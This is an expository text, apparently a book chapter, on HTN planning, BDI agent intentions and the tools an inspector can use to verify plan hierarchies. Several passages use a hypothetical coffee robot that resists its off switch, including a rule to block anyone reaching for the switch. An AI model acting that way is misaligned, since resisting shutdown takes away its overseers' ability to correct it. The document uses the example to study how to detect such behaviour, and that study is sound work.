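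If every method fixes the complete order of its steps, HTNs can describe exactly the context-free languages, the class to which most programming-language grammars roughly belong. For example, a task *visit-boxes* might have one method that does nothing and another that opens a box, performs *visit-boxes* again, and closes a box. Its plans consist of any number of openings followed by the same number of closings. Ordinary planning with a goal state, one opening action and one closing action can't describe that set, because its finitely many facts can't track an unlimited count. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a financial example, in which an agent may spend only as many times as it has already earned.

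Methods that leave the order of subtasks open are even more powerful, because the steps of two tasks can mix. Höller and colleagues show that HTNs with such methods can produce languages that are not context-free, though these languages all fall within the larger class of context-sensitive languages.

This power can make a hierarchy uninformative. Consider a task *carry-on* with one method for each action ("do this action, then *carry-on*") and one method that stops. These methods generate every possible sequence of actions, so the library fits any behaviour, and the resulting tree shows only that the agent did one action after another. If a hierarchy matches a system's behaviour, an inspector should check how much other behaviour it would also have matched.

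### Questions that no program can always answer

No program can determine whether an arbitrary HTN problem has a solution. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved this in the 1990s, and Geier and Bercher give the proof in their simpler formalism. It starts with two context-free grammars and turns each into a set of methods. The initial network contains one compound task from each grammar, in no fixed order. Each task decomposes into a word of its grammar. The preconditions of the actions make the two words alternate letter by letter, and each letter of the second word must match the one just produced by the first. So a plan exists exactly when the grammars share a word, and it was already known that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

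A planner can still search for a plan and will eventually find one if it exists, but if none exists, it may never stop. Bercher and colleagues show that the problem stays undecidable even when compound tasks have preconditions and effects, under each of the rules they analyse.

Restrictions do help. These are the main results for problems in which the facts are simple propositions, as in the locked room:

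| Restriction | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| every network fixes a complete order | EXPTIME-complete (time exponential in the problem's size) |
| no network has any ordering constraints | PSPACE-complete |
| at most one compound task per network, after all the actions (*regular* problems) | PSPACE-complete |
| the planner may add actions that no method lists | decidable, with at most exponential memory |

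Regular problems are exactly as hard as ordinary planning without a hierarchy. They are no harder because the planner has to finish the actions in the current network before it splits the one compound task, so the network stays short and the planner has to store little besides the current state. They are also at least as hard, because *carry-on* is regular and, with a goal added, can represent any ordinary planning problem.

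The last row describes *task insertion*. If a compound task turns up somewhere below itself in a decomposition tree, the planner can remove the part of the tree between the two occurrences and insert the lost actions directly. It therefore needs to consider only the finitely many trees without such repetitions. Geier and Bercher also limit the number of insertions that a shortest solution can need. However, task insertion makes HTNs less expressive. Höller and colleagues show that HTNs with task insertion can describe only regular languages, the simplest of the classes here. For instance, they cannot require exactly two knocks, because the planner may always insert a third.

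Results from 2025 and 2026 show that a library's appearance reveals little about how hard it is to plan with. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, loosen regular problems in two ways. Some methods may put the compound task first instead of last, and the initial network may contain several compound tasks. Neither change alone makes the problem harder than PSPACE. When all methods put the compound task first, they search backwards, regressing through the actions. Both changes together make the problem undecidable, even with two compound tasks at the start. They also note that the 1996 paper usually cited for regular problems defines the term more broadly than later work does, so they prove the result for the narrower definition too.

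Planning can also be hard with a tiny library. Zhang and Bercher (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, study problems with a single compound task and two methods, one that stops and one that adds a fixed bundle of actions and repeats the task. If each round must finish before the next begins and there is a goal to reach, the problem is still PSPACE-complete. In their proof, the bundle contains every action of an ordinary planning problem, along with extra actions that cancel all but one of them in each round. The only choice in the hierarchy is whether to do another round or stop, and the rest of the planning consists of ordering the actions within each bundle. If rounds can overlap, the problem becomes Ackermann-complete, which means it is still decidable, but the computation required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

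The PSPACE result from Lauer and colleagues, for networks with no ordering constraints, is more encouraging. In these networks, the methods determine only how many times each action occurs, and simple equations can express those counts. Any order in the plan has to come from the actions' preconditions. These problems are no harder than ordinary planning but can express more, including the two knocks. Planning becomes harder again when actions have uncertain outcomes. Dekker and Behnke, in *Hardness of Chosen Length Planning Games*, prove that one class of HTN problems with such actions is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can take exponential memory.

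These results matter to an inspector because the same limits apply to natural questions about a hierarchy. For example, an inspector might ask whether an agent with a given library could ever perform some particular action, such as switching off an alarm. Brand and colleagues note that the question of whether a plan exists reduces easily to this one, so for unrestricted libraries no program can always answer it, even with the complete written hierarchy.

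One can also ask whether a given library could have produced a recorded sequence of actions, a question relevant to programs that try to infer an agent's task from its behaviour. It is decidable but NP-complete, so no known method always answers it in polynomial time. Brand and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete even without compound tasks, when the network is a collection of separate lists and there are only two kinds of action, neither with preconditions or effects. The difficulty is working out which action belongs to which list, as if several stacks of cards had been shuffled together. The question is easy for fully ordered libraries. It is also easy for networks of actions alone if at most a fixed number of tasks can run side by side, not counting tasks with no ordering constraints.

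### Where the tree and the purposes come apart

Suppose the robot has to both tidy and leave, in any order. Regression found a plan for this with four steps: fetch the key, unlock the door, hang up the key, walk out. With the library above, that plan isn't a solution, because every step in a decomposition tree has exactly one parent, so two tasks can't share a step. Put-away and by-door each bring in their own fetch-key. The second fetch-key can never run, because no action puts the key back on the table once the robot has taken it. The planner will therefore send the robot out of the window. An observer who can see a usable door may look for the reason in the robot's goals, but the reason is that the two tasks can't share a fetch-key.

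Goal tasks fix this. If both methods contain "achieve has-key" instead of "fetch-key", the robot fetches the key for whichever task comes first and already has it for the other. The plan has four steps again, but the tree still lists fetch-key under only one task. If that task is *leave*, it looks as if the robot fetched the key to get out and then happened to have it while tidying. But it would have fetched the key even if nobody had asked it to leave. The plan's causal links show that the key is used for both tasks.

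Suppose by-door includes a step where the robot knocks on the inside of the door before unlocking it, and that knocking has no preconditions or effects. Every plan from this method includes the knock, and in the tree it is at the same level as unlock-door. The rules that Bercher and colleagues survey don't exclude it. Even the rule about causal links requires only chains between the preconditions and effects of *leave*, and doesn't require every step to lie on one. An inspector could catch the knock by also flagging every step from which no chain of links reaches the goal.

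But causal links are a poor guide to a step's purpose when the point of a task is to perform it. On the round trip, the flight out puts the traveller in New York, and the only later step that requires this is the flight home. If we read the links as a record of purposes, we would conclude that people go to New York in order to come back. Similarly, a measure of the sonata can be part of the piece without making the next one possible. So a step without links may be unnecessary, or it may be part of what counts as doing the task. The knock is unnecessary if the task is to leave but essential if the task is to leave politely, and in the formalism only the task's name distinguishes the two cases.

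In the last case, an action would help but no method lists it. Say the key is in a drawer, and the robot has an action that moves it from the drawer to the table. Regression would find this action at once, because fetch-key needs the key on the table. An HTN planner can't use it, and if the window is nailed shut, the planner will report that the robot can't leave. Geier and Bercher cite this as a main criticism of HTN planning: the agent copes badly with situations the methods' author didn't foresee.

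Task insertion solves the problem. The new action has no parent in the tree, but its causal link to fetch-key explains why it is in the plan. However, task insertion doesn't require an inserted action to be useful. The four-step plan now counts as a way of leaving, with hang-key as an extra, and also as a way of tidying, with the unlocking and walking out as extras. Under the original methods, it still doesn't count as doing both. An inspector who allows for unlisted actions can attribute the task "leave" to any behaviour that includes fetching the key, unlocking the door and walking out in that order, even if the robot empties a safe in between.

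## Subgoals as commitments: BDI agents

A planner can find both the door route and the window route for the robot in the locked room, but neither plan shows which route the robot will take or whether it will stick to that route when something goes wrong. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store this information as intentions, the goals and plans they have committed to, alongside their beliefs about the world and their desires about how it should be.

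The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that people often decide in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Their desires and beliefs don't favour either option in such cases, so he treats the decision as a further state of mind, an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), two computer scientists who turned the idea into logic and software, report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubt whether an agent needs all three attitudes (belief, desire and intention). An agent with unlimited time could perhaps work out the best action afresh at every moment, but commitments are more useful when thinking takes time.

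### Three roles of an intention

In Bratman's theory, an intention does three jobs that a mere desire does not:

- It poses a problem. An agent that intends to get outside has to find a means of doing so.
- It rules out options that conflict with it. Someone may want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is only time for one. To *intend* both would be irrational.
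- It guides the agent's efforts. The agent tries to bring about what it intends, checks whether it has succeeded, and adjusts or tries again if it hasn't.

Bratman's best-known example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, concerns two pilots who want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and after much worry he has decided to go ahead. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them as a means.

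The difference between the pilots shows up in all three roles. If neither pilot knows when the school is full, only Terror Bomber has to find out. If an attack elsewhere would help the war but cause the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to rule it out, but Strategic Bomber can order it. If the children survive the raid, Terror Bomber has a reason to come back, while Strategic Bomber has one only if the plant is still standing.

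The same questions apply to the robot. Fetching the key also leaves the table empty. If the robot intends the table to be empty, it should remove a cup that someone puts there, but if the empty table is a side effect, it should ignore the cup.

Di Nucci objects that the example doesn't specify what the pilots believe. If both think that either bombing would work, it is unclear why Terror Bomber chooses the children. If Strategic Bomber doesn't believe that killing children would weaken the enemy, he might do exactly what Terror Bomber does once he comes to believe it. Di Nucci is objecting to the moral principle that causing harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology, as he says in the longer extract in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. The psychological distinction still holds, but the objection matters to an inspector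 because an agent that doesn't intend some harm today might intend it tomorrow if its beliefs change, even if its final goal stays the same.

Purposeful behaviour doesn't always reveal an intention either. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and the player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. He sensibly tries for both because that improves his odds of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally. But he couldn't rationally intend to hit both, and he treated the two alike, so he didn't intend to hit the first. An observer who saw only the hand that hit the target would think he was more committed to hitting it than he was.

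### How long a commitment lasts

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned these roles into logic. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), they build intention out of belief and choice. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has $p$ as a persistent goal, relative to a reason $q$, if

1. it believes that $p$ is false at present;
2. it has chosen a future in which $p$ is true later; and
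3. it will not give up this choice before it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ is false.

The reason $q$ can be another goal. For example, the robot may have has-key as a persistent goal relative to its intention to open the door. Without the clause about $q$, the agent is "fanatical" and gives up the goal only when it is achieved or impossible.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. This lets them write different degrees of stubbornness as separate axioms. The most stubborn is *blind* commitment:

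$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{A}\Diamond p) \rightarrow \mathrm{A}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{A}\Diamond p)\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathrm{BEL}(p)\big)$$

Here A means "on every branch", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Under this axiom, an agent that intends $p$ to come about keeps intending it until it believes $p$. This "until" also allows the intention to last forever, so the axiom doesn't guarantee success. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes $p$ possible, and an *open-minded* agent drops it when it no longer has $p$ as a goal.

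Suppose the lock breaks for good and someone nails the window shut. A blindly committed robot will keep intending to get outside for as long as it runs, while a single-minded robot will drop the intention once it believes it can't get out. If the exits still work but nobody needs the robot outside any more, only the open-minded robot can drop the intention.

### The patient who doesn't intend the pain

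Logics of this kind have trouble distinguishing the two bombers. They represent an intention by a set of possible futures, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. If she selects only futures that she believes possible, every selected future with a filling also contains pain, so under this logic she intends the pain by intending the filling. In the same way, Strategic Bomber would intend the deaths. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues call this the side-effect or "package deal" problem in their lecture slides (2017).

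Rao and Georgeff avoid the side-effect problem by weakening the link between intention and belief. Every future tree that the dental patient believes possible must contain one that she selects, but she may also select others. If one of these contains a painless filling, pain is no longer part of every selected future. The solution works formally, but the modeler has to add the extra future for each side effect, so the logic doesn't explain which effects are side effects. A milder form of the problem also remains, since anyone who intends to post a letter still intends to post it or burn it, because the second follows from the first by logic alone.

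Cohen and Levesque's definition relies on persistence instead. If the patient hears of a painless drill, she stops choosing a future with pain, although the pain has neither happened nor become impossible, so pain was never a persistent goal. This is close to Bratman's third role, but it works only if the agent's beliefs can change. If an agent will always believe that two facts occur together or not at all, it adopts and drops both as goals at the same times, and the definition can't distinguish them. Has-key and an empty table would be such a pair if the locked room had no hook.

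A third approach, in Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, gives the agent a ranked list of goals. It distinguishes goals that come from a single active entry from those that follow only from several entries or from the agent's knowledge. For example, a dental patient has "get my teeth fixed" on her list. Pain follows from that entry only given what she knows about dentists, so it is not a goal that comes from a single entry.

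BDI programs also keep lists, with each intention stored as an entry in memory, so they mostly avoid the problem. Adding an entry for fetching the key doesn't add one for emptying the table.

### A program for the locked room

AgentSpeak(L) is an abstract language that Rao published in 1996. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe it as an older system, PRS, stripped to its bare essentials. Programmers usually run it through an interpreter called Jason. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs, perhaps some initial goals, and a library of plans. As Léveillé (2025) explains in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, a plan for a goal has three parts: the goal that triggers it, some guard conditions, and the steps to carry out.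 An exclamation mark indicates a goal. For the robot, the library might be:

```
P1  +!outside   : true           ← !door_open; walk_out
P2  +!outside   : true           ← open_window; climb_out
P3  +!door_open : door_open      ← (nothing)
P4  +!door_open : not door_open  ← !has_key; unlock_door
P5  +!has_key   : has_key        ← (nothing)
P6  +!has_key   : key_on_table   ← fetch_key
```

P4, for instance, means: if the goal door_open comes up and you don't believe that the door is open, pursue the goal has_key and then unlock the door. The interpreter repeats a cycle:

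1. It updates the beliefs from what the robot perceives. Every change of belief is an *event*, and so is every new goal.
2. It picks an event and finds the plans whose trigger matches it and whose guards hold.
3. It picks one of these plans. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If the event is a subgoal of a running plan, the new plan goes on top of that one, so an intention is a stack of plans.
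4. It picks an intention and carries out the next step of the top plan, which is either an action or a new subgoal.

Suppose somebody gives the robot the goal outside, and the interpreter happens to pick P1.

| What has just happened | Steps left in each plan, top of the stack first |
|---|---|
| P1 starts | outside: !door_open, walk_out |
| P4 starts | door_open: !has_key, unlock_door · outside: walk_out |
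| P6 starts | has_key: fetch_key · door_open: unlock_door · outside: walk_out |
| the robot fetches the key | door_open: unlock_door · outside: walk_out |
| the robot unlocks the door | outside: walk_out |
| the robot walks out | (empty) |

In the third row, an inspector can see why the robot is reaching for the key, just as one could look up the goal above any goal in the General Problem Solver. In the fourth row, has_key is no longer on the stack, so the intention doesn't show that the robot still needs the key it is holding. A partial-order planner would have kept a causal link from fetch-key to unlock-door. Here, if someone takes the key away, the intention stays the same until unlock_door fails.

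The stack shows one path through a larger structure, the *goal-plan tree*. Its root is the goal `outside`, which branches into the alternative plans P1 and P2. P1 leads to the subgoal `door_open`, which branches into P3 and P4, and P4 leads to `has_key`. The agent can achieve a goal by completing any one of the plans directly below it, but to complete a plan it must achieve all of that plan's subgoals.

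### When the lock jams

Now suppose the robot has the key, but the lock jams and unlock_door fails. AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step, according to Sardina and Padgham (2007) in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*. The robot might then give up on leaving, even though it could still get out through the window beside it.

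Most implemented BDI systems try another plan first. The language CAN makes this explicit by storing the remaining alternatives along with the plan in progress. For the goal door_open, the only alternative is P3, which doesn't apply because the door is shut. So door_open fails, and P1 fails with it. The goal outside still has another plan, P2, so the robot opens the window and climbs out, still carrying the key. An observer who saw only the end would think the robot wanted the key as an end in itself, since it left by a route that doesn't require one.

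An agent can also be too persistent. Sardina and Padgham describe a thirsty person who goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds only bottled water, because the soda has sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, because it holds on to a subgoal as firmly as to a final goal. An agent written in their own language, CANPLAN2, gives up on the soda and buys the water. When its plan gets stuck, a CANPLAN2 agent switches only if it can act on an alternative right away. Otherwise it waits, because the obstacle may disappear. With the window nailed shut, the robot would therefore keep its intention and wait at the jammed lock.

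### Calls and conditions

The program uses the name door_open for both a belief and a goal, but AgentSpeak doesn't connect the two. The step !door_open calls whatever plan has that trigger, and the goal counts as achieved when the plan ends. If the body of P4 were just fetch_key, the interpreter would mark door_open as done while the door was still locked. Such goals are *procedural*, whereas a *declarative* goal is a condition that the agent can check.

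P3 supplies part of the missing connection by letting the robot skip the key if the door is already open, much as a goal task does in an HTN. But the interpreter checks P3's guard only when it chooses a plan for door_open. If someone opens the door while the robot is on its way to the table, the robot will still fetch the key and unlock the door.

CAN combines both kinds of goal in the construct $\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s, P, \varphi_f)$. The agent runs the program $P$ to achieve the condition $\varphi_s$, and the goal fails if $\varphi_f$ becomes true. For the robot, $\varphi_s$ could be that the door is open and $\varphi_f$ that the lock is broken beyond repair. If $P$ ends and the door is still shut, the agent runs $P$ again. If the door opens for any reason while $P$ is running, the agent stops, even if it is partway to the table. An inspector who finds a declarative goal therefore knows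 what would satisfy the agent, while one who finds a procedural goal knows only which routine the agent is running.

### Dropping a subgoal with its parent

A subgoal has no point once the agent has achieved its parent goal, found the parent goal impossible or abandoned it. An agent that keeps the subgoal anyway at least wastes effort, and it can do worse, as when the coffee robot keeps resisting the off switch after it has delivered the coffee.

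In AgentSpeak, the stack handles the last case, because when the agent abandons a goal, every plan above it on the stack is removed too. But the language has no built-in check for whether a goal lower down has already been achieved. Bordini and colleagues add one by giving each plan a condition that holds when its goal has been achieved. The interpreter tests these conditions at the start of every cycle, from the bottom of the stack upwards. If somebody carries the robot out of the room, the condition for outside holds, and the interpreter removes door_open and has_key at the same time. CANPLAN2 also handles impossible goals, if the programmer has written a failure condition.

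The logics differ on this too. Cohen and Levesque's clause about the reason $q$ permits an agent to give up a goal when it has lost its reason for it, but doesn't require it to. Khan and Lespérance prove the stronger result that dropping a goal also removes its subgoals, unless what they require has become inevitable, while dropping a subgoal leaves its parent in place. In their example, an agent wants always to be rich, adopts working hard as a means to being rich, and adopts being energetic as a means to working hard. If it drops working hard, it also drops being energetic but still wants to be rich. They get this result by storing each subgoal together with its parent, as "be rich *and* work hard", and having the agent delete every entry that implies the dropped goal.

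Their definition assumes that a subgoal has only one parent, so it doesn't fit a robot that needs the key for both the door and the hook. The robot should keep the subgoal has-key if it gives up on the door. An AgentSpeak robot can do this because each of its two intentions has its own has_key subgoal.

### Looking ahead and choosing late

A plan library looks a lot like a set of HTN methods. A plan's trigger corresponds to a compound task, its guards to a method's preconditions and its body to the method's subtasks. The main difference, as de Silva (2018) explains in *Addendum to "HTN Acting"*, is when the program chooses. An HTN planner works through the consequences of each choice before it recommends a first action. A BDI agent picks a plan, starts acting, and makes later choices as they arise. The planner can guarantee that its plan works, as long as no action fails and nothing interferes,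 while the BDI agent can respond quickly to changes and recover from failures.

This has more to do with how the program uses the recipes than with the recipes themselves. De Silva mentions an HTN planner, JSHOP, that other researchers changed so that it carried out each chosen method at once. It then reacted to changes as well as the commercial BDI system JACK. (The recipes aren't quite interchangeable, since HTN methods allow more ways of interleaving steps than languages such as CAN.)

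Choosing late can be costly. Give the robot a second goal, tidy, with the plan

```
P7  +!tidy : true  ← !has_key; hang_key
```

The robot now has two intentions, and the interpreter takes steps from both. After the robot fetches the key, the interpreter may run hang_key before unlock_door. The key then stays on the hook permanently, so the robot has to leave through the window. If the window is nailed shut, the robot can't leave. A planner that looked ahead would have unlocked the door first.

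Bratman's second role should prevent this, because an intention to open the door should rule out giving up the key. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, describe an agent's current intentions as a "screen of admissibility". But Khan and Lespérance note that most BDI languages don't check whether a new plan is consistent with the agent's other goals and plans. Intentions in these programs lead to subgoals and guide action, but often don't screen out conflicting plans. An inspector who finds two conflicting intentions in such a program therefore shouldn't assume that one of them is a pretence.

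De Silva's running example shows the strengths of each approach. A Mars rover has to deliver soil data and a soil sample to its lander and process some images. Driving to the lander and processing the images each use half the battery, and the rover can do neither with half a charge or less. If it drives first, it can't process the images without recharging, and it may lose them. If it processes the images first, it can still send the data by radio, although the sample stays on board. A planner can compare the two orders in advance, while a rover that chooses as it goes may drive first and only then find that it can't process the images. But if that rover has committed to driving and happens to process the images first, it can send the data by radio instead when it finds that the battery is too low to drive.

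Some languages, such as CANPLAN (on which CANPLAN2 builds), let the programmer request HTN-style planning for particular goals and leave the rest to be settled during execution. Planning ahead lets an inspector see more, because a planner produces the whole decomposition tree before the first action. With a BDI agent, the inspector can see only the current stack and the tree of options, although verification tools can examine every path through that tree.

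### Reactions that no goal explains

So far, every plan has had a goal as its trigger. AgentSpeak also allows a change of belief to trigger a plan, which makes it easy to write three rules for the locked room that mention no goal at all:

```
R1  +key_on_table : true  ← fetch_key
R2  +has_key      : true  ← unlock_door
R3  +door_open    : true  ← walk_out
```

The robot fetches the key when it sees it. Having the key triggers R2, and the open door triggers R3. The robot takes the same three actions as before, in the same order, but each rule creates a separate intention containing a single plan. An inspector who stops the robot at the lock finds the step unlock_door and the event that triggered it, but nothing that refers to *outside*.

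Bordini and colleagues argue that plans of this sort are common and cause trouble. A typical example is a plan to make tea that is triggered by the belief that one is thirsty. The programmer's purpose was to have tea, but the resulting intention isn't attached to any goal. The programmer also can't reuse the plan to make tea for another reason, such as serving a visitor. Similarly, a cleaning robot may have a rule to return to its charger when the battery runs low. The rule serves the goal of keeping the charge above some level, but only the designer knows that.

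They require every plan to have a goal as its trigger, and they allow reactive rules only inside such plans. A rule then applies only while the agent is pursuing the goal that contains it. They test this on an agent that invites bids for a job, waits until everyone has answered or four seconds have passed, and hires the winner. In ordinary Jason, the rules for incoming bids are not contained in a goal. The agent considers them even before it has finished sending invitations, and they can trigger the hiring step more than once, so the programmer has to add a check. In the new version, the rules belong to the goal of collecting bids, and hiring is a separate, later step that the interpreter can identify in advance. The new version was also faster in a trial with eleven bidders, though they say this may be particular to the example.

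The same change would help with the coffee robot. As a free-standing rule, "if someone reaches for the switch, block them" fires whether or not there is coffee to deliver. Inside the plan for delivering coffee, the rule stops applying once the robot no longer has that goal. But the nesting shows only where the programmer put the rule. A rule that makes the robot knock on the wall whenever it hears a noise could also sit inside the plan for the goal outside, and the interpreter would list that goal as the reason for every knock.

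## What can be checked when the hierarchy is written down

Anyone can read the locked-room robot's plans in a minute. Working out everything the robot might do is harder, because that also depends on which plan the interpreter picks, which actions fail and what else happens in the room. The obvious way to find out is to run the program many times.

### Counting the runs

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many different runs of a BDI agent there are to check. Suppose a goal has two plans of one action each, and the agent tries the other plan if one fails. The agent can succeed in four ways (either action works at once, or either fails and the other works) and fail in two (both actions fail, in either order). In general, if each of the two plans can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways, the goal can succeed in $2s(1+f)$ ways and fail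 in $2f^2$ ways.

If a plan has several subgoals, the number of ways it can succeed is the product of the numbers of ways each subgoal can succeed, so the counts rise quickly with each layer of the goal-plan tree. The smallest tree that Winikoff and Cranefield tabulate has three layers of goals, with two plans for every goal and two subgoals for every plan above the bottom layer. It contains 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions.

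| Layers of goals | Successes / failures if the agent never retries | Successes / failures if it tries the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| 2 | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 / 614 | about 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Without retries, the three-layer tree has 742 runs, which a tester could easily go through. With retries, it has so many that testing them all at a million a second would take more than nine months. Real trees are less regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the runs of a tree that the carmaker Daimler used to manage business processes. It has 57 goals and, on their most cautious assumption, about 1.6 trillion runs.

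The failed runs are also hard to reach, because retrying usually succeeds. In a tree with three layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal fails in 72% of runs without retries but only 0.81% with them.

A tester may not need to see every run. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) counts the tests needed to follow every branch of the program at least once, and the 62-action tree needs only 141. Running that many is feasible and would expose a plan that never works. But Winikoff regards this coverage as a minimal requirement, because what happens in one part of a BDI program can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a robot that turns to the window after the lock jams is carrying the key, while one that starts with the window isn't. Testing either run would cover the window branch, so the other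 could go untested.

### Exploring every state

*Model checking* covers all the runs without going through them one by one, because many runs pass through the same states and the checker has to explore what follows from each state only once. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses it on programs in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak. The paper's checker, AJPF, executes the program itself rather than a simplified model of it, on a modified Java virtual machine that can go back to any earlier choice and take a different option.

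The inspector writes the property to check in a logic with operators for what the agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I, a goal for which it has selected a plan) and did last (A). The symbol □ means "always". For example, the robot should never have the goal of getting the key while it believes that the door is open:

$$\Box\,\neg(\mathrm{G}\ \text{has\_key} \wedge \mathrm{B}\ \text{door\_open})$$

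The AgentSpeak program for the locked room violates this when someone opens the door while the robot is on its way to the table. A checker will find this run if its search includes the door opening at that moment.

Dennis and colleagues test an agent systematically by working out from its code which percepts could reach it and supplying them at random. At each random draw, the checker branches and follows every possible outcome. To limit the search, they treat reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent acts. The check would therefore miss a fault that appears only when a new percept arrives while the agent is reasoning.

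The main case is a satellite that must take its place in a formation. It has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, so it can switch lines if one bursts. The code wasn't written for verification. The developers had already tested it on hardware and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted faults. Model checking still revealed situations they had missed, such as a repaired thruster that reports a fault again, and the developers added plans to handle them.

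The researchers then proved that if the satellite always gets a route when it asks for one, it will eventually believe either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. With all three thrusters able to fail, the check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes on a laptop. A similar check without faults covered 33 states in ten seconds. To show that the satellite reaches its position despite a fault, assuming that switching fuel lines fixes it, they had to let only one thruster fail, because the search was too large with all three. The checker is therefore exhaustive only over the inputs someone chose to include, which the paper lists for each result.

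The same method can check whether an agent pursues a goal, even when nobody can prove that the agent will achieve it. In another example, a robot lifts rubble off earthquake victims. Nobody can prove that the robot will free a victim, since the rubble may never clear. But Dennis and colleagues proved that once the robot believes a person is at some location, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free.

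### What a goal must and may bring about

A model checker needs a specific property to check. An inspector who doesn't yet know what to ask can start with *summary information*, a list for each goal of what it requires and what pursuing it can change. De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, give an algorithm that computes this from the bottom of the goal-plan tree upwards:

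1. The effects of an action come from its description.
2. An effect of one step in a plan is *certain* for the whole plan if no later step might undo it. Otherwise it is *possible*, unless a later step is sure to undo it.
3. An effect is certain for a goal if it is certain under every plan for that goal, and possible if it occurs in the list for any of them. The goal requires that the guard of at least one plan holds.

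The algorithm assumes that a plan will succeed whenever its guard holds and nothing interferes. Most of the locked-room plans have the guard "true", so they first need stricter ones. Leaving by the door, for instance, should require that the robot is inside and that the door is open or the key is within reach. Working through the steps by hand then gives:

| Goal | Requires | Must bring about | May also bring about |
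|---|---|---|---|
| outside | inside | outside, not inside | has-key, key off the table, door-open, window-open |
| door_open | door-open, or else inside with the key in hand or on the table | nothing | door-open, has-key, key off the table |
| tidy | inside, with the key in hand or on the table | key-on-hook, not has-key | key off the table |

An inspector can see from this table that tidying conflicts with the door route, because tidying always leaves the robot without the key and may also leave no key on the table.

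The second row doesn't list the open door as a certain effect, although the door is always open once the robot has achieved door_open. The algorithm misses this because one of the plans for that goal does nothing. The plan's guard requires the door to be open already, but the algorithm doesn't infer anything from guards. De Silva and colleagues include this among the cases in which the algorithm misses effects that are certain. They also prove that every effect it lists as certain is certain.

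The list of possible effects can include some that never occur. In one example, an office worker has drinks after work on Fridays and then travels home, by car if sober. The worker never drives after the drinks, but the algorithm still lists the fuel for the drive home as a possible effect.

The table also describes only how things stand at the end. The robot has to hold the key to hang it up, but has-key doesn't appear among the effects of tidy, because hanging up the key undoes it. The summary also wouldn't show that a plan had switched off an alarm and later switched it on again. An inspector needs the model checker to see what happens in between. With these limits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, as long as no goal can appear again below itself in the hierarchy.

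### Reading an explanation off the tree

An inspector can use the goal-plan tree and a record of the run to explain why the agent took a particular action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) builds on an earlier method for doing this. The earlier method collects the goals above the action, the conditions that made the chosen route possible or ruled out others, and the agent's preferences among the routes that were open.

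In the example, an agent wants coffee. It can get it from the kitchen with a staff card (its own or a colleague's), from Ann's office if she is in, or from a shop, where it has to pay. If it picks up its own card, the full answer to "why?" has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, its own card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Winikoff's new version can also be used to answer questions like "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" by leaving out whatever the two options have in common. The answer then has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one.

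The goals and conditions in such an answer come straight from the program and the run, but the method infers the preferences from the choice itself. If an option was open and the agent didn't take it, the method counts it as less valued. For the locked-room robot, the answer would include a preference for the door over the window, although the interpreter merely happened to pick that plan. (A programmer can make the answers more accurate by attaching explicit values to the options.)

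Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, analyzing responses from 104 participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those given none.

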